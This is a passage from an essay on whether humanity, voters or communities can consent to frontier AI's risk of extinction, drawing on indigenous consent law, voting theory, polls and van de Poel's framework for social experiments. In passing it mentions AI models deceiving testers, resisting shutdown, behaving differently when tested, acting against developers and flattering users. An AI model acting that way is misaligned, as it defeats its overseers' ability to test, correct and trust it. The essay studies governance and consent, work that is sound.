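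Someone could argue from *Saramaka* that one people may refuse on everyone's behalf. The Inter-American Court of Human Rights forbids restrictions on land rights that would endanger a people's survival, and Colombia's Constitutional Court requires consent when a project puts a group's existence at risk. Human extinction would end every people. If these rulings applied to AI, states would need consent from each of the world's roughly 5,000 indigenous peoples before allowing its development. If each had an independent 0.1% chance of refusing, the chance that they all agreed would be below 1%.

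The rulings do not extend that far, because they concern what a state owes to peoples under its authority when it interferes with their land. The argument also has a moral difficulty. Pacific islanders who may lose their homes to rising seas could want sunlight dimmed, while Saami herders oppose it. Both groups have the same kind of claim, and free, prior and informed consent provides no way to choose between them, because it was designed for disputes between a people and outsiders.

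A community's consent can't bind the rest of the world. One of two band councils of the Haida, an indigenous nation on Canada's Pacific coast, approved an experiment that put iron into the ocean, but many Haida rejected it. Even if every Haida had agreed, their consent would not have covered other people who depend on the same ocean.

Calling for humanity's free, prior and informed consent could also harm the peoples this standard was made for. Suriname argued in the *Saramaka* case that special laws for tribal peoples might discriminate against everyone else. The court answered that treating people differently is not necessarily discrimination when their situations differ. That answer is harder to defend if everyone holds the same right. A government could then claim consent from a national vote in which the Saramaka were a small minority.

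Some extensions do no such damage. The court applied rules made for indigenous peoples to the Saramaka, who are not indigenous to Suriname, because they had a similar bond with their land and similar communal institutions. The Saami Council and its allies also opposed geoengineering on behalf of people everywhere. But they can argue for everyone's interests without extending indigenous peoples' particular right to everyone, and so can critics of AI.

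### What AI developers could borrow

Even if humanity can't give FPIC, developers could adopt much of its procedure, including asking early. Indigenous groups have learned to say no before a project starts, because once a company has spent heavily on it, the spending becomes a reason to finish. By the time an AI company is ready to release a model, it has already paid for the training. If people had a say before the company built the data centre, they could still ask for something different, such as AI for medical research instead of a system more capable than people.

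The question put to a community also has to cover what its members care about. Harvard asked its committee about a balloon experiment, but the Saami wanted to discuss whether anyone should control the sky. Sikina Jinnah, a member of that committee, advises researchers to introduce people to the idea and seek their reactions first, then involve affected communities more closely as an outdoor experiment approaches (UC Santa Cruz, 2024). An AI company that asks only whether its latest model is safe enough may likewise miss people's objections, which could be about losing their work or about a few companies deciding for everyone.

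Above all, the people asked must be able to say no and have it change what happens. Harvard's researchers promised not to fly without their committee's approval, and when the committee advised them to wait, they did. A developer could make a similar promise to an outside body, naming the training run or release that a refusal would stop. It would have to make this commitment before promising the model to investors and customers, while it could still accept a refusal.

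## Consent by vote, by representatives and by public opinion

A parliament or the voters could serve as an outside body with the power to stop a training run. Democracies already expose people to dangers they voted against. They build reactors and raise speed limits, and many have sent conscripted young men to war. If a majority may impose those dangers, perhaps it may also accept the risks of AI on everyone's behalf.

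### How a vote binds the people who lost it

Locke argued that people who form a political society consent to be bound by its majority, because a society that needed everyone's agreement could never act. This might explain how a majority can bind a country's founders, but almost everyone alive today lives in a country that other people founded.

Later theories justify majority rule without relying on the losers' agreement. One is based on fairness. People who share a road need a single speed limit even if they disagree about what it should be, and giving each of them one vote treats them as equals. In 1952 the mathematician Kenneth May proved that majority rule is the only way to choose between two options that always gives a result, treats all voters alike, favours neither option and lets one person's change of mind break a tie.

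Another theory is that majorities tend to be right. The Marquis de Condorcet worked out the mathematics in 1785. If 10,001 voters judge a factual question independently, and each has a 51% chance of answering correctly, the majority will be right about 98% of the time. This falls to about 2% if each voter's chance is 49%.

Because neither theory needs the loser's agreement, many philosophers say that a vote makes a decision legitimate, but they do not call the result consent. A woman who votes against a new airport and loses should not sabotage the runway, but she did not agree to the noise. When a parliament decides, even people on the winning side have agreed to less than they would have in a direct vote, because they chose their representative for many reasons and the airport may not have been one of them.

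People who lose a vote can usually campaign to reverse it, and a later council can close the airport, but nobody could reverse human extinction. A fair procedure might therefore favour the option that allows a different decision later, as many constitutions do when they require more than a simple majority for an amendment. That would mean giving up May's condition that the method favour neither option. Conscription shows that a legislature can sometimes impose a serious risk of death on people who object, but a state normally conscripts soldiers to defend the country, and it exempts children, who would also bear a risk of extinction.

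### Who should have a vote

According to the all-affected principle, everyone whose interests a decision affects should have a say in it. This is too broad. Robert Nozick imagined a woman with four suitors whose lives will all change depending on whom she marries. None of them should get a vote on her choice. A narrower principle could cover only interests protected by a right, such as the right to life. It would exclude the suitors, who have no right to marry her, but would still apply to a risk of extinction.

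The political theorist Robert Goodin pointed out that we also can't know whom a decision will affect until we know what the decision is, so we would have to include everyone it might affect. Taken literally, this would give nearly everyone on Earth a say in nearly everything. Everyone should have a say in decisions about a technology that might kill everyone, even though it would be absurd to apply the same rule to school lunches in Denmark.

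Some philosophers would give a vote only to people who have to obey the resulting law. Kenyans don't have to obey American law, so on this view they would have no right to a say in how the United States regulates AI. This view seems too narrow, because by the same reasoning a country could poison a river that flows into its neighbour without consulting anyone downstream.

Most frontier developers work under the American or the Chinese government. The United States has about 4% of the world's population and China about 17%, which leaves nearly four-fifths of humanity with no vote in either country. Chinese citizens can't vote their national leaders out either. Donald Trump won the 2024 presidential election with about 77 million votes, equal to a little under 1% of the world's population. People elsewhere have limited confidence in both governments. When the Pew Research Center surveyed 25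 countries in 2025, a median of 37% trusted the United States to regulate AI effectively, and 27% trusted China.

In 2016, according to Truthdig, Sam Altman told The New Yorker that OpenAI was planning a way for much of the world to elect representatives to a new governance board. His reason was that he would resent having no say himself. OpenAI never held such an election.

### The case for asking the public

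In *AGI and Democracy* (2024), an essay for Harvard's Ash Center, the philosopher Seth Lazar and the former White House adviser Alex Pascal argue that debating guardrails for artificial general intelligence (AGI) is not enough, and that the public should first decide whether it wants AGI at all. They define AGI as a system that can perform any human cognitive function at least as well as the median person, and argue that it could disrupt economies, politics and culture more than any earlier invention. They see building AGI as a choice, as the world's restraint over human cloning suggests, and argue that in a democracy this choice belongs to the people. A few people at a few companies are now making it for everyone, which Lazar and Pascal call self-evidently undemocratic.

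Some companies invite the public to comment on how their models should behave. Lazar and Pascal welcome this but distinguish democratic inputs from democratic control, because a company that accepts inputs still decides which questions to ask. They expect investors who have put in tens of billions of dollars to set the agenda in the end, whatever the company's legal structure. They propose remedies including public oversight and a well-funded public alternative to the private laboratories.

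They also argue that an AGI which did exactly as people asked could still end democracy. If it governed better than people do, voters would be tempted to let it run schools and agencies, then set priorities, until they had nothing left to decide. A vote for AGI might therefore be one of the last votes that mattered. If a person can't validly agree to become a slave, it is doubtful that one generation of voters could give up self-government for all later ones.

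The argument doesn't depend on a risk of extinction, so someone who thinks that risk is a fantasy can accept it. But "self-evidently" is too strong. Nobody held a referendum on the car or the internet, and few people think their inventors acted undemocratically, since legislatures could regulate both as problems appeared. Lazar and Pascal therefore also need to claim that AGI might be impossible to correct later. Häggström's call for well-informed elections on AI risk needs the same claim but can defend it more easily, because extinction can't be corrected.

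### Objections to a vote

Voters may know too little to decide. The Pew Research Center has surveyed more than 5,000 American adults and 1,000 AI experts. In results published in 2025, 56% of the experts expected AI to have a positive effect on the United States over the next 20 years, compared with 17% of the public. If the experts are right, the public resembles Condorcet's voters who are each right only 49% of the time. But many of these experts work on AI for a living, and understanding how a model works isn't enough to judge how much risk other people's children should bear.

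Better information might not make people more favourable to AI. For *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025), the polling firm Bryson Gillette tested 2,000 American adults in late 2025 on what AI can already do. Of those who scored highest, 72% opposed developing superhuman AI under current conditions, compared with 49% of those who scored lowest. People earned points for knowing that AI can deceive humans and resist being shut down, so the test partly measured awareness of AI's dangers, which weakens this evidence. But among people who described their own knowledge as advanced or expert, an unusually high share, 46%, supported unrestricted development.

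A citizens' assembly could inform voters without selecting them for their opinions. In 2016 and 2017 an Irish assembly of 99 randomly chosen citizens heard evidence about abortion and recommended changing the constitution, which voters did in a 2018 referendum. A similar assembly on superintelligence could question both Hubinger and his critics. Voters' ignorance is therefore a reason to inform them before a vote, and only a weak reason for companies to decide alone.

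A more serious objection is that elected governments have already decided. American politicians know about the warnings and could have banned frontier development, but they have let it continue. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports that President Trump has resisted a slowdown because China might gain an advantage. This policy has some legitimacy for Americans, since a government may act against public opinion without losing its authority. But that legitimacy is weak, because Congress has mostly declined to act and few Americans can have voted with superintelligence in mind. In March 2026, 74% of Americans polled said the government was not doing enough to regulate AI, up from 69% a year earlier (Quinnipiac University Poll, 2026). The policy also has no authority over people in other countries, such as Kenya or Brazil.

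Trump's worry about China suggests another objection, that rival states won't wait while a democracy consults its citizens. If China would build superintelligence anyway, Americans couldn't escape the risk by voting no, and they might reasonably prefer their own companies to build it first. This is a good argument to put to voters, and some have already heard it. *Voters say go slow on AI development* (Balara, 2025) describes a Fox News poll in which 8 in 10 registered voters favoured a careful approach and 2 in 10 preferred rapid progress to stay ahead of countries like China. Voters could also choose a conditional policy, such as stopping if China verifiably stops too.

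Majorities can also sacrifice minorities. Suppose superintelligence would add 20 years to every life if it went well but carried a 30% risk of killing everyone. If people counted only their own expected years of life, those with fewer than about 47 years left would gain from a launch. In the United States that includes nearly everyone over 35, who could outvote the younger adults, and children would have no vote. Real voters don't seem to reason this way, since in Bryson Gillette's survey the opponents of superhuman AI were older than average and its supporters younger. But a majority could still impose such a risk, and constitutions guard against this by protecting some rights from an ordinary majority. If people have a right not to face a serious risk of death, a vote alone can't remove it.

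### The Statement on Superintelligence

On 22 October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns against extreme risks from technology, published a one-sentence Statement on Superintelligence. It calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is "strong public buy-in" and scientists broadly agree that developers will build it safely and keep it under control. The first signatories included the AI pioneers Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton. Bloomberg's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025) reported that the Duke and Duchess of Sussex and Donald Trump's former strategist Steve Bannon were also among them. Tens of thousands of people have signed the statement.

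Under the Statement, companies could not build superintelligence until the public had agreed, whereas at present they may build it unless a government stops them. The Statement would also, sensibly, have scientists judge whether the technology was safe and the public judge whether to accept it. But it doesn't define "strong buy-in", which could mean 51% or 80%, of Americans or of everyone, in a referendum or a poll.

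The institute's own publicity blurs the difference between asking Americans and asking humanity. In Hardin's press release, *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*, the institute's director, Anthony Aguirre, complains that no developer has been "asking humanity if this is OK" and adds that the institute did ask, although it had asked 2,000 adults in the United States.

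The closest thing to a formal decision since then is the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, a bill that Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar unveiled on 23 September 2026. According to *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (SmarterArticles, 2026), it would outlaw superintelligence, temporarily halt work on frontier models, and set penalties similar to those for illegal work on nuclear weapons. A vote on the bill would oblige members of Congress to take a public position. If they rejected it, developers could claim more democratic support than they can now, though only from Americans. No country appears to have held a referendum on whether anyone should build superintelligence.

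### What people tell pollsters

The institute's poll, which Bryson Gillette carried out between 29 September and 5 October 2025, is among the most detailed. Respondents read a description of superhuman AI that mentioned enormous benefits and extreme risks. Under current conditions, 64% opposed developing it, including 30% who thought nobody should ever develop it and 34% who would allow it once it was confirmed to be safe and controllable. Another 16% would let development continue as normal business or faster, and 16% had ambiguous views. Two-thirds considered possible human extinction a good reason not to develop it, and 58% considered an end to disease, ageing and death a good reason to develop it.

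In the Future of Life Institute's *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025), only 5% of respondents wanted development "as quickly as possible". The institute's president, Max Tegmark, concluded that 95% of Americans don't want a race to superintelligence, but that 95% includes people who would leave the matter to normal business and people who had no clear view. A fairer summary is that opponents outnumbered supporters by four to one, and that about half the opponents might change their minds if the technology were safe.

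Other polls have asked directly about the end of humanity, with very different results. YouGov (2025) asked 1,770 American adults for Yahoo in October 2025, and in March 2026 YouGov asked about technology in general. Jain's *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (2026) reports a poll of 3,008 registered voters by *The Argument*, an American magazine, taken before the September resignations. POLITICO polled 2,064 adults just after Coxon resigned, and the Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) followed at the end of September.

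| Poll | What it asked Americans | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Jain, May–June 2026 | Whether humanity is likely to go extinct because of AI | 27% said it was likely |
| YouGov, March 2026 | How concerned they are that a technology will end the human race | 41% very or somewhat concerned |
| YouGov, October 2025 | How likely it is that "AI will destroy humanity" at some point | 53% very or somewhat likely |
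| POLITICO, September 2026 | How great the risk is that advanced AI will someday destroy humanity | 63% at least a moderate risk |
| Quinnipiac University Poll, September 2026 | How concerned they are that future AI could threaten human survival | 73% very or somewhat concerned |

Some of the difference may come from the September warnings, but much of it probably comes from the wording. A person can be concerned about a disaster, or see a moderate risk of it, while thinking it unlikely. The October 2025 question also set no date and offered no "not sure" option, so people without an opinion had to choose an answer anyway.

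Other answers in the same survey suggest that many opinions were loosely held. While 61% thought it likely that AI would never surpass human intelligence, 63% thought it likely that AI would become too intellectually advanced for humans to control, so at least 24% must have called both likely. The 53% is therefore poor evidence of a settled forecast by half the country.

SmarterArticles claims that the September warnings moved public opinion, but its evidence comes from polls that asked different questions. Repeating the same question is a better test. In a September 2026 Quinnipiac University poll, 53% said AI would do more harm than good in their daily lives, little changed from March. Pew has also repeated a question over several years, and found that the share of Americans more concerned than excited about AI rose from 37% in 2021 to 52% by mid-2026. Concern was therefore growing long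 before Coxon's resignation, and the resignation's effect on opinion remains unclear.

Concern about AI is lower in much of the world than in the United States. Pew's 25-country survey asked how people felt about AI in daily life. The median share who were more concerned than excited was 34%, while 42% were equally concerned and excited and 16% were more excited. About half of Americans were more concerned, compared with 16% of South Koreans. South Koreans who enjoy using AI might still refuse a risk of extinction, but American polls are a poor guide to what humanity thinks.

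Wording matters just as much when pollsters ask what to do about AI. In POLITICO's poll, 48% preferred pausing development and 31% preferred continuing it. When the Quinnipiac University Poll offered four options, 47% chose to slow down and only 30% chose to stop developing powerful systems until their safety could be evaluated. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) also reported a preference for slowing development over stopping it. In October, 64% told the Associated Press and the research centre NORC that AI was developing too fast, 27% that the pace was about right and 8% that it was too slow. A few days before the November midterm elections, *Superintelligent AI Could Impact How US Citizens Vote Next Week* (Mousicos, 2026) reported that over half of US voters opposed companies building superintelligence.

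Poll questions are more informative when they mention a trade-off. In June 2026 the AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* reported that 86% of 1,007 likely voters wanted a guaranteed off switch for the most powerful systems. That question mentioned no trade-off, and it is hard to see why anyone would refuse an off switch if it had no downside. The Quinnipiac University Poll also found 86% support for independent safety standards, but its question added "even if it slows down AI development", so its result is much better evidence that people would give something up for safety.

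Few people treat the issue as urgent. In Jain's poll, only 6% of voters named AI as one of their two most important issues. A quarter of all voters thought extinction likely but did not rank AI that highly, and they made up over nine in ten of those who thought it likely. Some may have been guessing, and others may worry more about a hospital bill due next week, but a voter who ranks healthcare first has not thereby agreed to a risk of extinction. Politicians can ignore these voters' views on AI without losing many votes, so elections show almost nothing about what voters would accept.

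### Opinion and permission

The polls are good enough to refute the claim that the American public has agreed to the race for superintelligence. Their samples, sponsors and questions varied, but in every poll that asked about pace, far more people favored caution than speed. A developer who said that society had accepted the risk would have to explain why so many people say they want the race to slow down or stop.

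A favourable poll would help the developers' case much less than these polls hurt it. Suppose 90% of Americans in a sample of 2,000 said that companies should build superintelligence. They would be giving an opinion in a survey that bound nobody, many after less than a minute's thought, and they could not have known that a company would treat their answers as permission to risk their lives. They also had no authority to answer for anyone else. A pollster can use their answers to estimate what other people think, just as a doctor can use a survey to estimate how many patients would accept an operation, but the doctor must still ask each patient before operating.

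## New technology as an experiment on society

The Belmont Report set standards for medical research and left "social experimentation" to others. In their textbook *Ethics in Engineering* (1983), the philosopher Mike Martin and the engineer Roland Schinzinger argued that an engineering project is partly an experiment on the people who use it or live near it, because engineers start without knowing everything about their materials or their customers and learn the rest from what happens. Introducing a technology into society is a social experiment in this sense if people can learn its effects only by using it. Martin and Schinzinger concluded that engineers owe the public the same duty of informed consent that researchers owe their volunteers.

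They knew that engineers often can't identify everyone a project will affect. For such cases they proposed widely circulating the information a rational person would need, in a form people can understand, and having a group consent on behalf of many others who share its interests, concerns and exposure to the risk.

A residents' association near a planned chemical works might qualify. Frontier AI exposes everyone to the same risk of extinction, but people's interests differ. An association of cancer patients might accept a launch that an association of parents refuses, and neither could consent for the other.

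Ibo van de Poel, a Dutch philosopher of technology, raises two more problems in *An Ethical Framework for Evaluating Experimental Technology*. The first is that Martin and Schinzinger don't make clear whether the group must be unanimous. If it must, one member can still block the project. If a majority is enough, van de Poel doubts that the result is still informed consent. The second problem is that the information a rational person would need may not exist yet, though this is less serious if people know that nobody has it.

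### Mistakes outside the laboratory

The German sociologists Krohn and Weyer (1994), in *Society as a laboratory*, argue that people mostly tolerate scientists' frequent mistakes because those mistakes are confined to the laboratory. Researchers are free to fail as long as they can reverse or interrupt their work, or its effects outside the laboratory are too small to matter. But they cannot fully learn in a laboratory how a nuclear reactor, an insecticide or a missile defence system will behave in the world. Once the technology is in use, the public suffers the consequences of the mistakes.

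In 1974 a major American study of reactor safety left out the possibility that burning cable insulation could start a serious accident. The next year someone at the Browns Ferry nuclear plant in Alabama used a candle to look for leaks and caused a serious fire. When engineers tested electrical safety systems with such fires in mind, they found unexpected deficiencies in almost all American reactors. Krohn and Weyer see a dilemma here, because engineers develop theories of safety to prevent accidents but need accidents to test them.

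Even a clear lesson from an experiment may go unused unless somebody has a duty to act on it. In 1957 the German company Boehringer warned other manufacturers that some weedkillers contained dioxin, a highly poisonous by-product, and told them how to produce less of it. The American company Dow filed the letter and forgot it. Factories kept using the old process, and in the 1960s the United States sprayed a herbicide mixture contaminated with dioxin over Vietnam.

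### The control dilemma

The British scholar David Collingridge explained in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980) why such lessons often come too late. While a technology is new, people can still change it but don't know what it will do. By the time they know, changing it has become slow and expensive. *Social Control of Technological Risks* traces the difficulty to the people and institutions that have adjusted their behaviour to the technology, and to groups with an interest in keeping it. For example, by the time scientists understood what car exhaust did to the climate, whole cities depended on driving.

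One response is to predict the effects better. Van de Poel thinks prediction has limits and can draw attention to thrilling but unlikely scenarios, such as "grey goo", in which tiny robots copy themselves until they have consumed the planet. Mollen (2025), in *LLMs beyond the lab*, suggests that worries about superintelligence might belong in the same category. The comparison is not very convincing. Eric Drexler, who came up with grey goo, later said it was unlikely and that other concerns about nanotechnology deserved more attention, whereas Hubinger, who works on preventing an AI catastrophe, still considers one a serious danger.

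The other response is to introduce a technology gradually and keep the ability to change course. Van de Poel takes this idea from several earlier thinkers. The philosopher Karl Popper wanted reformers to test changes in a small part of society before extending them. Collingridge favoured technologies that remain flexible, and the political scientist Aaron Wildavsky stressed resilience, the ability to cope with surprises.

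### Sixteen conditions in place of consent

To turn these ideas into a standard, van de Poel sorted the requirements of the Nuremberg Code, the Declaration of Helsinki and part of the Common Rule under four principles of medical ethics. He then adapted the requirements to technology. The table gives the result in simplified wording.

| Principle | No. | Condition |
|---|---|---|
| Avoiding harm | 1 | There is no other reasonable way left to learn about the risks and benefits |
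| | 2 | Somebody monitors the data and risks while protecting privacy |
| | 3 | Those in charge can change or stop the experiment, and are willing to |
| | 4 | They contain the risks as far as is reasonably possible |
| | 5 | They scale up deliberately, to avoid large-scale harm and learn more |
| | 6 | The set-up stays flexible and avoids locking society in |
| | 7 | The experiment does not undermine resilience |
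| Doing good | 8 | It is reasonable to expect social benefits |
| | 9 | It is clear who is responsible for each task, from setting up to stopping |
| Respect for autonomy | 10 | The subjects have information about the experiment |
| | 11 | Democratically legitimate bodies approve it |
| | 12 | The subjects can influence how it is set up, run and stopped |
| | 13 | The subjects can withdraw |
| Justice | 14 | Vulnerable people stay out of it, get extra protection or particularly benefit |
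| | 15 | Hazards and benefits fall fairly |
| | 16 | Harm is reversible or, failing that, the victims receive compensation |

Conditions 10 to 13 replace individual consent. The public gets information, as a patient does, but a parliament or similar body gives permission. Van de Poel calls this a form of collective consent. The rights to influence and leave the experiment, together with the three conditions of justice, are meant to protect people in the minority.

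Van de Poel weakened some of the medical rules when he adapted them. The Nuremberg Code forbids experiments that researchers have reason to expect will kill or disable someone, while he asks only for reasonable containment of risks. He also dropped the requirement that benefits outweigh risks, because nobody can calculate the balance for a new technology. Dropping it makes sense for a technology like Google Glass, one of his examples, because society would probably survive its worst effects. But a technology with a 10% chance of killing everyone could meet condition 8 if it was also likely to cure diseases. For catastrophic risks, the framework also needs some limit on the danger.

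Van de Poel treats each condition as a duty that stronger moral reasons can override, so failing one does not automatically rule a technology out.

### How frontier AI compares

The conditions apply both to AI products that people already use and to a possible catastrophe, and developers come much closer to meeting them for the products.

| Conditions | Evidence in the developers' favour | Evidence against them |
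|---|---|---|
| Prior testing, containment and gradual release (1, 4, 5) | In April 2026 Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview, a model with exceptional hacking ability, only to selected organisations, so that they could secure their software | Anthropic chose the stages itself and released a model of the same class for general use in June, though with extra safeguards |
| Monitoring (2) | In 2025 Anthropic detected and disrupted a hacking campaign that used Claude | Developers can't watch what people do with models they have downloaded, and some models notice when they are in a test |
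| Ability and willingness to stop (3) | In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to its model GPT-4o within days because it flattered users too much | Meta's open-weight Llama models had passed a billion downloads by March 2025, and Meta can't recall them |
| No lock-in or loss of resilience (6, 7) | Customers can switch between rival companies' models | When OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT in August 2025, users protested, and it restored the model for paying customers within days |
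| Benefits and clear responsibilities (8, 9) | AI helps people write software and study proteins, and leading companies publish safety policies | Each company answers at most for its own models, and nobody answers for the race between them |
| Information, approval and influence (10, 11, 12) | Companies publish reports on new models, and Chinese regulators vet public chatbots before launch | Chinese citizens can't vote out the government that appoints those regulators, and no elected body approved Mythos Preview |
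| Withdrawal (13) | Users can close their accounts | Nobody can withdraw from a risk of extinction |
| Vulnerable people and fair shares (14, 15) | Many services set a minimum age and offer a free version | Age limits don't protect children from extinction, and the profits go to the companies' owners |
| Reversibility or compensation (16) | In 2025 Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle authors' claims over pirated books | After extinction there would be nobody to compensate |

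The release of Mythos Preview is a good example of scaling up deliberately. It gave defenders time to repair their software before attackers could get a similar tool. But a staged release like this protects the public from people who might misuse a model. A model that acts against its own developers can start doing so during training or while staff use it inside the company, before any outsider has access.

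People can quickly come to depend on a model. GPT-4o had been available for little more than a year when its removal caused the protests. A company can overrule disappointed customers, but it would find it much harder to refuse hospitals or power companies that had reorganised their work around a model.

Companies and governments could meet many of the conditions but have not. A parliament could require its approval before the largest training runs. Companies could stop publishing the weights of their most capable models, although this would hurt independent researchers and small firms considerably and would not retrieve the copies people already have. Governments could make one body responsible for monitoring the whole race.

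Van de Poel and three colleagues turned the conditions into practical procedures for a small case, testing AI in education (Dekker, Bredeweg and colleagues, 2025, *Ethical procedures for responsible experimental evaluation of AI-based education interventions*). Researchers would start with small controlled tests and move on to larger trials in classrooms. The paper recommends the procedures where the teacher keeps control, and would make them compulsory once the teacher starts to hand over supervision to the software. Frontier AI now does long tasks with little supervision, so the same reasoning would make such procedures compulsory for it too.

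A risk of extinction makes other conditions impossible to meet. Nobody can withdraw, reverse the harm or compensate for it. Developers can't keep vulnerable people out of the experiment or give them special protection, so condition 14 could be met only if vulnerable people particularly benefited, as a child with an incurable disease might. Stopping the experiment is possible before a catastrophe but not afterwards. Most of the impossible conditions were meant to protect the minority, so democratic approval justifies less for AI than in van de Poel's framework.

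An emergency could still outweigh the missing conditions, as it would for the mission to deflect an asteroid. But developers would then have to show that there is an emergency and no safer remedy. Otherwise, they can respect the conditions only by running a different experiment, with systems too weak or too well contained to threaten everybody.

### Tests that people can't leave

Withdrawal is difficult even when nobody's life is at stake. Joost Mollen, a philosopher at Delft University of Technology, argues in *Prototype Ethics* (2025) that researchers who test new technologies in streets, homes and workplaces often can't uphold informed consent or the right to withdraw without severely altering the research. Someone who doesn't want to take part in a test of smart street lights would have to avoid the street.

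In *LLMs beyond the lab*, Mollen applies this to large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots. Developers need tests in ordinary life because laboratory tests may miss abilities that nobody thought to look for. But employees can hardly avoid a system their employer is testing, and people may not know that they are part of a test. Mollen also doubts that the tests lead to safer models as reliably as van de Poel hopes. A manufacturer can redesign a toaster that catches fire, but developers have no simple way to remove one fault from a language model, and an organisation that only pays for access can't change the underlying model.

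Mollen (2024), in *Towards a research ethics of real-world experimentation with emerging technology*, objects that university researchers usually need ethical approval for such experiments, while a company can often run much the same study without it. When the two work together, the university can leave the part that would need approval to the company. Mollen sees no difference between the studies that would justify the unequal rules and wants similar standards for universities and companies.

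Mollen concludes that such research needs a new ethics of its own, though a developer might take the work as evidence that the right to withdraw is unrealistic and that society should give it up. The cases also differ greatly in what people stand to lose. Somebody who can't avoid the street lights may lose some privacy, and a city council could reasonably decide that the test is worth it.

### Whether calling it an experiment matters

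The philosopher Martin Peterson thinks that nobody should treat new technologies as social experiments. In a reply, *Why New Technologies Should be Conceived as Social Experiments* (2013), van de Poel describes Peterson's objection: the proposal replaces the question of whether a technology is ethically acceptable with the question of whether it is an acceptable experiment. Oxford University Press' *Technology Assessments and Social Experiments*, a summary of a chapter in Peterson's textbook, grants that the new question might be easier but notes that no institution has formally tested the idea. Peterson's *What is the Point of Thinking of New Technologies as Social Experiments?* (2017) criticises three possible reasons for adopting the idea. According to Mollen, Peterson considers the comparison essentially irrelevant.

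The label "experiment" doesn't explain why a dangerous technology is wrong. Suppose a company knew that its product would kill one customer in ten. Selling it would hardly be an experiment, since the company would have nothing left to find out, but it would be worse than selling a product whose dangers nobody knew. Meyer's finding that people are averse to experiments is another reason not to rely on the label.

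The comparison is still useful in practice because anyone who runs an experiment has to decide beforehand what to measure and which results would make them stop, whereas a regulator who asks only whether a technology is acceptable may answer once and never return to the question. Few AI companies have said publicly what result would make them stop trying to build superintelligence.

Other critics doubt that these are experiments. Krohn and Weyer themselves require hypotheses, a set-up that can test them, and an organised research process. Without such a process, they would speak of "hazardous evolutionary changes". The sociologist Brian Wynne objected that experts often don't state or even recognise the assumptions that a technology tests, so society can't learn from the outcome. Krohn and Weyer answered that experts know some of these assumptions and that only the public is unaware of them.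 Van de Poel accepts that there is often no single experimenter, and included condition 9 for that reason.

Frontier AI is closer to a real experiment than most technologies are. A training run has a start date, a research team and an executive who approved it. Before OpenAI finished training GPT-4, it used much smaller models, trained with at most a ten-thousandth of the computing power, to forecast accurately one measure of how well GPT-4 would predict text. But no company has an equally precise hypothesis about how its next model will affect employment or whether a superintelligent successor would obey the company, so Wynne's objection still applies to those effects.

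### When the first error is final

Trial and error works because people survive their errors. Reactor engineers could learn from the fire at Browns Ferry because it did not destroy the plant. If an AI system killed everyone, nobody would be left to correct the design.

A good safety record is also weak evidence against a rare catastrophe. Suppose each release of a new model carries the same independent risk. To be 95% confident from experience alone that the risk is below 1% per release, people would need to see about 300 releases without a catastrophe. If the risk were in fact 1%, humanity would have only about a 5% chance of surviving an experiment of that length.

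Developers can reply that researchers can learn from the smaller mistakes of weaker models, rather than from catastrophes, and use each one to make the next model safer. This is the strongest argument for releasing AI gradually, and it is probably right for faults that look much the same in weak and strong models, such as a tendency to flatter users. It is less convincing for dangers that appear only when a model becomes capable enough. Mollen notes that larger models may show abilities that smaller ones lacked, although researchers dispute whether these abilities appear suddenly. A model that could deceive its testers might also behave well until it no longer had to.

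Gradual release can therefore reveal many problems, but it may miss the most important one. To find that one, developers have to rely on what they can learn before release, for instance by examining a model's internal workings or testing it in isolation. Van de Poel's first condition already requires this, and it should count for much more when a failure would be irreversible.

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute published an open letter, *Pause Giant AI Experiments*. It asked all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, and to use the time to develop shared safety rules that independent experts would oversee. The letter also said that decisions about whether to risk losing control of civilisation "must not be delegated to unelected tech leaders". No general pause followed, and Elon Musk, who had signed the letter, announced his own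 AI company, xAI, that July.

The letter applied the word "experiments" to training as well as release, which makes sense if a model can be dangerous before any customer uses it. It also said that laboratories should develop powerful systems only once they are confident that the effects will be positive and the risks manageable. Collingridge would have doubted that anyone could be confident so early. Such a demand would be unreasonable for most technologies, because society can try them and recover from mistakes. But if the first serious error could be irreversible, it is reasonable to ask for the evidence first, even if it takes a long time. The six-month pause the letter proposed had no particular connection with how long it would take to get that evidence. The institute's later Statement on Superintelligence fits the argument better, because it sets conditions, rather than a date, for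 lifting its ban.

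## Nuclear testing and other exposures of the world without consent

On 16 July 1945 the Manhattan Project, the secret American programme to build an atomic bomb, exploded the first one in the New Mexico desert, in a test called Trinity. Before the test, physicists had to ask whether it could end life on Earth. Häggström considers Trinity the one striking precedent for what AI companies are doing. The disaster the physicists had worried about turned out to be impossible, but the test did endanger ranchers whom nobody had warned.

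### Whether the air would burn

In 1942 the physicist Edward Teller asked colleagues at Berkeley whether an atomic bomb could heat the air enough to fuse its nitrogen nuclei, releasing enough energy to spread the reaction through the whole atmosphere. J. Robert Oppenheimer, who soon afterwards became director of the bomb laboratory at Los Alamos, took a train to discuss it with his superior, Arthur Compton. According to *Manhattan Project astrophysics* (Wiescher and Langanke, 2024), they concluded that they needed further experiments to be sure. Hans Bethe, who led the theoretical work, estimated that the bomb would not get nearly hot enough. But nobody could strictly rule out the reaction, because the rate at which nitrogen fuses had not been measured.

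Bethe, by contrast, called the idea "absolute nonsense" in a 1991 interview and said he had been completely certain before the test (reprinted in Horgan 2023, *Oppenheimer, Bethe and the Doomsday Hypothesis*). The historian Alex Wellerstein suspects that Bethe was tired of the subject by then and played down the concerns of 1945.

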